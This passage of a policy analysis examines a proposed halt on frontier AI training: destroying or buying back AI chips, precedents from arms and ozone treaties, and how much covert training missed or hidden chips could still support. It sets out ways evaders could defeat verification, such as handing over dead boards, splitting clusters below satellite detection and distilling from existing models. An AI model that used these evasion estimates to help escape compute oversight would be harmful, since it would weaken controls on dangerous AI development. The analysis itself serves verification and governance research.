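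A government that bought chips back could still train AI on them. If it bought and kept 1% of the world's stock, it would have about 480,000 H100e, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in 35 minutes. The purchase would keep those chips away from companies and criminals, but rival governments would want to see them destroyed or under seal.

Inspectors have to check that they have the right chips before any are destroyed. An owner could hand over dead or counterfeit boards and keep the working ones, and Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers aren't reliable against a determined cheat. Inspectors could switch on a random sample and have each chip sign a message with its built-in key, if it has one. They would then watch a machine shred the processors and memory. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires a certificate for each destruction and bans salvaging parts without permission.

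Shredding capacity should not be a problem. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the roughly 20 million chips that existed in late 2025 would weigh 325,000 tonnes if they were all in such servers. The world throws away about 62 million tonnes of electronics a year.

The cost of lost use is much larger. Most H100s rent for $2 to $7 an hour, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from a company that rents them out. At $2 an hour, a chip rented out all year earns about $17,500, so an owner who switches it off loses the price of a new one in less than two years. For the roughly 38 million H100e in operation, the loss would be up to $670 billion a year. The real figure would be lower, because newer chips rent for less per unit of computing power and a halt would already have ended the income from large training runs. But governments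 that compensated owners for lost rent during a long halt would soon have paid more than the chips were worth.

### The argument for destruction

Supporters of destroying the chips want a longer breakout time. A government that expels inspectors from a large data center can complete a prohibited training run within hours or days. If it had no chips, it would have to make them first, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that replicating the chip supply chain would probably take more than a decade, even for a technologically advanced country.

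That estimate assumes the factories are gone too. Chipmakers sold 26 to 30 million H100e in 2026 through early December, or at least 75,000 a day. A government with access to working factories could therefore replace 100,000 H100e with less than two days' output, though the first chips would take several months to produce. Destroying the chips alone would extend the breakout time from days to months. To extend it to years, governments would also have to dismantle the factories.

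The extra months gained by destroying chips could still decide whether an agreement holds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers and finds that it lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks as installed computing power grows, so destroying chips would lengthen it for both countries.

Destroying chips would also remove the need to monitor their use. Inspectors would not have to tell training from inference or ask a military agency what its servers were for, because possessing a working accelerator would be a violation. They would still have to look for hidden accelerators, and gaming cards would remain in people's homes.

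Destroying declared chips would make hidden ones more valuable to a cheat. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s is tiny compared with today's stock, but if every declared chip were gone, it could be the most powerful AI cluster in the world. A country that had honestly destroyed its chips could not respond by restarting them. Destruction therefore requires more confidence in the chip census than monitoring does, even though distrust of verification is one of the main reasons to prefer destruction.

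The order of destruction would also be hard to negotiate. The United States has about 35 million H100e and China about 5 million. If both destroyed the same number, China would run out first, and if both destroyed the same percentage, the United States would keep its sevenfold lead until the last step. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is an encouraging precedent because, as Scher and colleagues note, it made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. Negotiators could similarly list chips by serial number, but chips are far easier to hide than battleships were.

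### Why MIRI's researchers would keep the chips

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips but decided against it. They consider it feasible to track the chips and verify their use, so they do not think a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips". Keeping the chips also gives countries a reason to join, since members could keep running existing AI services under supervision and outsiders could not buy chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may not strike the best balance between benefits and drawbacks.

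This argument is strong politically, because very few governments would join an agreement that began by destroying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of their companies' property and ending services that people rely on. It is weaker technically, because monitoring that could withstand a hostile state does not exist yet.

Keeping the chips in known facilities also makes it possible to destroy them as a fallback if a country keeps violating the treaty, according to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council could first call for sanctions or demand that the country give up its AI hardware. As a last resort, other members could sabotage the country's AI development by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. They would have to explain the action publicly, limit harm to civilians, and stop once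 the country had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips.

This fallback is believable against a small country with one large data center. It is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and together hold about 82% of the world's AI computing power. They would have to agree to destruction in advance, while they still trusted each other enough to cooperate. Barnett's shutdown would suit them better in a crisis, because they could switch everything off while inspectors investigated a suspected violation and switch it back on afterwards.

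### What a buyback would cost

Sellers were asking $25,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), about the same as a year earlier. Newer chips cost less for the same computing power. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $3 million and matches 180 H100s, which works out to about $16,700 per H100e. The table uses $30,000 as the high price, $16,700 as the low price, and 48 million H100e as the size of the whole stock.

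| What the state buys | H100e | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stock | 48 million | $800 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Everything outside the five largest owners | 14 million | $230 billion | $420 billion |
| Small clusters, if they hold 5% of the stock | 2.4 million | $40 billion | $72 billion |
| Small clusters, if they hold 1% of the stock | 480,000 | $8 billion | $14 billion |

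The second row assumes that the five largest owners still hold 71% of the total, as Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. The total could be 30 to 75 million H100e, so the whole stock might cost between $500 billion and $2.3 trillion. The American share would be about $580 billion to $1 trillion.

A full buyback would cost more than the chips alone. Epoch AI notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networks and buildings, and owners would want compensation for data centers that had lost their main use. Governments could afford even this, since $1.4 trillion is a little over 1% of the world's annual economic output, but they would get no services in return.

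Buying out the small clusters is much better value. If 1% of the stock were in 4,800 clusters with two resident inspectors each, and an inspector cost $200,000 a year, guarding them would cost about $1.9 billion a year, so buying them would pay for itself in four to eight years. Moving the clusters into a few monitored buildings would be cheaper still, so a government would mainly want to buy from owners who refused to move their chips or had nowhere to put them.

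### Broken chips and hoarding

A buyback has to include broken chips, because many of them are repairable. Suppose the government pays $30,000 for a working H100 and nothing for a broken one. If a repair costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, a workshop can expect to make money by paying up to $12,000 for a broken chip:

0.5 × $30,000 − $3,000 = $12,000

The workshop could sell the repaired chip to the government or, for a better price, to someone building a secret cluster. To prevent this, the government would also have to offer at least $12,000 for each broken chip. If 3% of the stock were broken, that would cost another $17 billion. For this reason, Scher and colleagues suggest buying broken chips at a reduced price and then certifying their destruction.

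Prices would rise as soon as people expected a buyback. Few owners would sell a chip for $20,000 if the government might soon pay $30,000. Traders would buy up old chips, and manufacturers would have a guaranteed customer for as many new ones as they could make. Governments would therefore have to stop production, or at least set a cutoff date for eligible chips, before announcing a price. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* predicts a similar problem for a state reserve that would buy new chips and lease them out, because the extra demand would probably raise the price of computing power. Governments would also need a lot of money up front.

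The price should also depend on the chip model. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, so paying the same for both would waste money on A100s.

Hoarding could get worse as the buyback succeeded, because each chip destroyed would make the rest scarcer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 40% as demand for AI services surged, even though newer chips were available. If production stopped while inference remained legal, owners might reasonably expect prices to rise much further. A government could counter this by lowering its offer over time, for example by 5% a month, which would cut it almost in half in a year, and by punishing possession after a deadline.

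If a buyback required proof of purchase, most smuggled chips would stay hidden. Without that requirement, the government could pay smugglers about $20 billion for the 660,000 H100e that they are thought to have brought into China. Paying is probably better once production has stopped, because it can no longer encourage people to smuggle new chips. But payment would not persuade a state to give up chips it had hidden for its own use.

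### What past programs removed and what they missed

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presents earlier treaties as evidence that governments have done similar things before, without suggesting that repeating them for AI would be easy. Four programs had to deal with a stock that already existed:

| Program | What it removed | Duration | What remained |
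|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 72,000 tonnes of declared agents | 1997–2023 | Undeclared stocks, including Syria's |
| US-Russian uranium deal | 500 tonnes of weapons uranium | 1993–2013 | More than 600 tonnes in Russia |
| Australian gun buyback | About 640,000 guns | 1996–97 | Perhaps 260,000 illegal guns |
| Montreal Protocol | Nearly all new production of CFCs | 1987–2010 | About 2.4 million tonnes in equipment and foam in 2002 |

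The program to destroy chemical weapons is the best evidence that rival states can verify destruction. International inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they operated, and Scher and colleagues note that countries declared 97 production facilities, most of which they have verifiably destroyed. The original deadline was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Much of the delay came from building special plants to destroy nerve and mustard agents safely, and shredding chips would not require such plants.

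Syria's case is more worrying for a chip agreement. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Syrian forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017, so inspectors had certified the destruction of only the part of the stockpile that Syria declared. The comparison also makes destroying chips look easier than it would be. Scher points out that governments owned the chemical weapons, whereas companies own most AI chips, and that almost everyone already considered the weapons dangerous. The weapons also didn't earn their owners money, as AI chips do.

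Under the uranium deal, Russia diluted uranium from about 20,000 warheads into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States for around $17 billion. The fuel supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for nearly two decades. The payments gave Russia a reason to continue the deal for 20 years, even as its relations with the United States changed. This supports buying chips rather than confiscating them. However, the deal covered only the uranium Russia had offered, and American monitors watched the dilution but not the dismantling of the warheads.

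Chips also have no equivalent of diluting bomb-grade uranium into reactor fuel. The diluted uranium is useless in a bomb until someone enriches it again, which takes a large plant and a lot of time. A chip that runs chatbots can be switched to training a new model the same day. Slowing the connections between chips would come closest to dilution, but technicians could replace the slow connections with faster ones.

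Australia acted much faster. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, the government banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought them from their owners over twelve months at fixed prices. It paid about A$304 million, or A$475 per gun, and raised the money through a temporary tax. The buyback collected perhaps a fifth to a third of the country's guns. Legal imports continued, and Australians now own more guns than they did before 1996, though mostly of types that remained legal.

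Chips should be easier to collect than guns, because they have fewer owners and better sales records. But the collection would have to be more complete. A gun buyback can miss many guns and still succeed, because each gun it removes reduces the danger a little, whereas a single leftover cluster can break a halt on training above 10^24 FLOP.

The Montreal Protocol phased out production of CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, but did not require anyone to collect the existing stock in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the remaining CFCs could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years.

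Leaving CFCs in existing equipment was acceptable for the sake of a simpler agreement, because the gas escapes slowly and each tonne does limited harm. With leftover chips, a single training run can do the damage. Scientists can also detect illegal CFC production by sampling the air, which is how they found an unexplained rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 and traced much of it to eastern China. Inspectors have no comparable way to detect a secret training run from a distance.

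Chipmakers and their customers would also have far more to lose from the destruction of chips than the CFC industry had from giving up CFCs, and CFC makers could sell substitutes. Nvidia's computing revenue was about $102 billion in the year to January 2025, ten times the CFC market of about $10 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Scher compares the CFC market with Nvidia's 2025 stock market value of $4 trillion, which exaggerates the gap because a market's size and a company's value are different measures.

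## How much illicit training the remaining chips could support

Even if governments found 99% of today's AI accelerators, one well-organized group could have about 10,000 H100 equivalents from the missing 1%. In four months, that cluster could do as much computation as Anthropic used to train most of the models it released in 2026. The chips would slowly wear out, but better training methods would more than make up for the losses unless a research ban stopped over 90% of algorithmic progress.

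### The estimate, term by term

Residual capacity is the training that chips outside monitoring could still perform. For a single actor, it is the product of several uncertain numbers:

residual capacity = stock × share missed × share one actor gathers × share still working × peak rate × utilization × time

The table gives a range for each uncertain term, for a training run that starts ten years into a halt.

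| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of accelerators, in H100e | 30 million | 48 million | 75 million |
| Share the census misses | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Share of those that one actor gathers | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Share still working after ten years | 39% | 66% | 74% |
| Utilization | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |

Any estimate of the share of chips that enforcement would miss is mostly guesswork, though smuggling gives some guidance. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 1.6 million H100e, is about 3% of today's stock. The share of the missed chips that one actor could gather is even harder to estimate. A company or criminal group that had to buy chips without attracting attention might get 2% of them. A state that had hidden the chips itself could have half or more.

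With the middle values, the group would have about 6,300 H100e still working after ten years:

48 million × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.66 ≈ 6,300

In 8-bit precision, they would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, 200 times the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement prohibits training. If the group had instead started on the first day of the halt and run its chips for all ten years, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This exceeds the loosest limit in the published proposals, though the group would probably divide the computation among several models.

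Multiplying all the low values together gives 4 × 10^23 FLOP, too little for a prohibited run, while multiplying the high values gives 6 × 10^28. Neither combination is likely. The missed and gathered shares account for a factor of 1,500 in the gap between these results, and the other four terms together account for a factor of about 110. A good census would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better data on chip lifetimes would.

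### What a hidden cluster could train

One group could gather roughly 1,000 H100e if the census missed 0.1% of chips and the group got 2% of those. If the census missed 1%, the same share would give the group 10,000. Reaching 100,000 would then take a fifth of the missed chips, which is probably realistic only for a state. The times below assume 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, and the power figures include cooling.

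| Cluster | Power | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 1.6 MW | 12 | 117 | 1,170 |
| 10,000 H100e | 16 MW | 1.2 | 12 | 117 |
| 100,000 H100e | 160 MW | 0.12 | 1.2 | 12 |

At 20% utilization, each training run would take 2.5 times as long. A covert project would also need computing time for experiments and failed runs. Satellites can usually spot data centers above 10 megawatts, so a group with 10,000 H100e would probably have to split them among several buildings and accept some loss of efficiency.

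The last column has mattered more since December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

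A cluster of 10,000 H100s could therefore match the compute behind most of 2026's Claude models in under four months, and 1,000 H100s could do it in a little over three years. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post adds that the total includes reinforcement learning after initial training, so a large amount of hidden compute at that stage can't explain the low figure.

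Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit precision, and that methods developed since then could reduce this to 10^26. At that precision, 10,000 H100s would need nearly two years for the larger run and about eight months for the smaller one. If Nesov is right, a hidden cluster that size would need longer to match the strongest public models, but still much less time than a halt is meant to last.

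Equal compute also doesn't guarantee an equally capable model. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. An evader who knew only published methods would need more compute for the same result. This protection is useful but temporary, because methods spread when researchers change jobs or publish. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, because capable models can fall below the higher figure. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in four months.

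### Which leftover chips matter most

The chips outside monitoring would come from three pools: recent accelerators that the census missed, older data center chips, and gaming cards.

The older data center chips are mainly Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and A100, released in 2020. Epoch AI's sales data include about 280,000 H100e of A100s sold from 2022 onwards, but no good public count of earlier sales exists. If Nvidia sold a million V100s, and another million A100s before 2022, these older chips would total about 720,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the current stock of accelerators.

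The next table estimates what one group could gather from each pool, using assumed shares. A census would probably miss a larger fraction of the older chips because their sales records are older and more of them have changed hands. If governments exempted gaming cards, none of them would be monitored.

| Pool | Total H100e | Outside monitoring | Share one group gathers | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
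| Recent accelerators | 48 million | 1% | 2% | 9,600 |
| V100s and A100s | 720,000 | 10% | 2% | 1,400 |
| Gaming cards | 8 million | 100% | 0.02% | 1,600 |

Missed accelerators matter most because they would give the group about three times as much computing power as the other two pools combined. They also have more memory and faster connections. Because they are newer, more of them would still be working late in a long halt.

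Old data center chips are less useful than their H100e total suggests. Neither the V100 nor the A100 supports the 8-bit format that H100s can train in, so a training run on them would take twice as long as the time listed in the table of training times. Old chips also use much more electricity for the same computing power. Eight V100s match one H100 but can draw 2,400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. By the tenth year of a halt, V100s would be up to 19 years old, and there is no good evidence on whether such chips last that long.

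A single retired supercomputer could still be enough to break a strict limit. Summit, for example, had more than 27,000 V100s, equivalent to about 3,400 H100s. Anyone who obtained them all in working order could pass 10^24 FLOP in a week at 50% utilization in 16-bit precision. Inspectors should therefore trace what happened to old supercomputers, even though the pool as a whole is small.

Reaching the gaming total would require gathering about 40,000 average cards, or 10,000 of the fast RTX 4090s, in one place. This total depends very little on the census. If governments missed only 0.1% of recent accelerators, one group's share of the missed chips would fall to 960 H100e, and gaming cards would become the larger source. Bulk purchases of gaming cards would then be the main gap left to close after a very successful census.

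### When worn-out chips reduce the danger

For an evader, better algorithms have the same effect as acquiring more chips. The capability of a hidden cluster therefore depends on a race between chip failures and efficiency gains:

effective capacity after n years = starting capacity × (yearly efficiency gain × yearly survival)^n

Effective capacity shrinks only if the yearly efficiency multiplier times the fraction of chips that survive each year is less than 1. If 9% of chips fail each year, 91% survive, so efficiency must grow by about 10% a year (1 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 1.10) to keep capacity constant. If 4% fail, it must grow by about 4%.

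The table uses the pessimistic failure rate of 9%, which favors the enforcers. Each entry shows effective capacity as a multiple of its starting value.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 22 |
| 3 times | 150 | 23,000 |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would have about 620 left after five years. If efficiency tripled every year, they could train a model that would have taken about 150,000 H100s at the start. If efficiency instead grew by 3% a year, the cluster's capacity would halve in ten years, so waiting would help the enforcers.

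The largest numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows whether efficiency could keep tripling for ten years. But the break-even rate is so low that even drastically slower efficiency gains would more than offset chip failures.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from three to 60 times, and Scher and colleagues use the lowest figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that were not evaluated on the same ones. It estimates a gain of about six times a year.

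The estimate of 60 comes from measuring how quickly later models match an earlier model's ability with less compute. Critics object that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used compute inefficiently. Inefficient runs are easy to improve on, so 60 is probably too high for steady progress. But an evader who wants to reproduce an existing model could still benefit once from this kind of catching up.

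Most of these measurements predate an apparent acceleration in 2026. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

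Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so this doesn't show that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. The evidence suggests that threefold gains are a conservative assumption for the period just before a halt.

Small clusters may benefit less than these figures imply. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In the paper's invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If hidden clusters got only half of a threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, their efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.7 each year. After five years, with 9% of chips failing annually, their effective capacity would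 be about 10 times larger, compared with 150 times larger if they got the full gain.

This correction helps a strict limit more than a loose one. A cluster of 10,000 H100e can reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days, so it could use most of the improvements companies had already made at that scale. Under a halt, though, researchers working in secret would have to test new ideas on small runs and might never discover the ones that help only large models.

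### How much a research ban could help

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes training general-purpose AI much cheaper, along with research on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. They think the ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. It would have to be very effective for chip failures to overtake progress:

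largest share of progress that can continue = ln(1 ÷ yearly survival) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly gain without a ban | Cut needed if 9% of chips fail | Cut needed if 4% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 91% | 96% |
| 6 times | 95% | 98% |

A model in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough idea of what such cuts would require. The model, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, combines research labor with the compute used for experiments:

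software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, and a ban cuts both labor and experimental compute to 10% of their earlier levels. Progress would also fall to 10% of its normal rate, so efficiency would grow about 12% a year, slightly too fast for a 9% annual chip failure rate to offset. If the ban instead cut experimental compute to 1% and labor to 10%, efficiency would grow about 4% a year. Chip failures would more than offset that gain at 9% a year and roughly cancel it at 4%.

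The result suggests that controlling compute for experiments is an important part of a research ban. This is easier when chips are in monitored data centers. However, the model describes companies that are adding researchers and chips, and it may not hold when governments remove 90% or 99% of them.

A ban also can't make people forget methods they already know, so an evader who started with old techniques could improve for years just by adopting published ones. Occasional breakthroughs are another danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would offset 21 years of chip failures at 9% a year.

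Barnett points out that research bans, which restrict human researchers, would also become much less effective as AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli's article cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50% after accounting for the company's growing R&D compute. Even at that lower share, AI could let a small secret team do far more than its size suggests.

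### Whether the frontier or a fixed level matters

Aarne and Petrie are less worried about efficiency gains because the same advances usually help the largest developers too. If a hidden cluster has a thousandth of a leading developer's compute and both become three times as efficient, the leader keeps its thousandfold advantage and can still use its better models for defense. They therefore think governing the most capable models of the time is probably enough.

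Under a halt, only the evader advances, so Barnett and the MIRI researchers who drafted the agreement ask whether the evader's model passes some fixed level of danger. Scher and colleagues also doubt that better defenses would be enough, because some technologies, which may include biological weapons, favor the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could do a lot of damage before everyone had adopted the new defenses.

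For a halt, the case for a fixed level is stronger, because a model that can cause a catastrophe doesn't become safe when a better one exists elsewhere, unless the better one can reliably prevent the harm. The defenders' lead would still give them some time. Suppose monitored facilities could keep running models trained with 100 times the effective compute a hidden cluster could provide. If efficiency tripled each year and the cluster lost 9% of its chips annually, it would catch up in 4.6 years. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 each year instead, it would take about 15 years.

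Some proposals try to use this lead deliberately. backslashN describes Plan A, which would let developers continue and publish their algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Monitored developers would have to advance fast enough to be ready before unmonitored chips became a threat. Anthropic's disclosure makes this harder, because hidden clusters need less compute than many had assumed. A reply to the post concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers expected.

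### Running models that already exist

Training limits don't stop anyone from running a model they already have. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold them, and 16 leave some room for the data being processed. The draft agreement exempts clusters of 16 H100s from monitoring.

A small cluster can also process a lot of tokens with a finished model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running the model takes about two. Sixteen H100s would need two years to train a 90-billion-parameter model on 1.8 trillion tokens, a run of about 10^24 FLOP. In the same time, they could process about 5.4 trillion tokens with the finished model. Running models is usually less efficient than training them, but at a fifth of the utilization the chips would still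 process about a trillion tokens.

Scher and colleagues accept this because they would let people keep using existing models. As of August 2025, they saw no clear sign that running those models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgment is more than a year old, and the estimates of AI's contribution to Anthropic's research make it less secure. Anthropic's strongest models are not available for download, but a thief or a government could run copies on unmonitored chips.

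Evaders can also improve existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. An exempt cluster of 16 H100s would exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for this further training in 73 days, but would take two years to exceed the limit for new models. The cluster limit is therefore much less effective at enforcing the ban on modifying old models than the ban on training new ones.

Someone with leftover chips could also use a strong existing model to generate training data for a new one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that such synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) can improve capabilities while using compute that regulations often fail to count. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, initial training accounted for 90–99% of a model's total training compute, so the compute used in that stage was a better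 guide to a model's abilities than it is today. An evader could combine a downloaded model with these methods to reach abilities that would normally require far more compute.

Aarne and Petrie accept that people could run and modify models on gaming cards, but expect little danger if developers keep the weights of powerful models secure. If a model's weights are already public, governments would have to monitor every cluster with enough memory to run it, and compressing the weights to half their size would cut the minimum cluster size from 13 H100s to seven. Barnett therefore argues that governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because they could never be sure of having deleted every copy.

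Some uses would still need a large cluster. Reasoning models perform better when they run for longer, and many copies can work on different parts of a problem. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required enough of this extra computation, only large clusters could produce them, and those would be easier to monitor. But if governments looking for illegal training missed a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the evader could also use it to run more than 600 copies of a one-terabyte model at once and have them do research.
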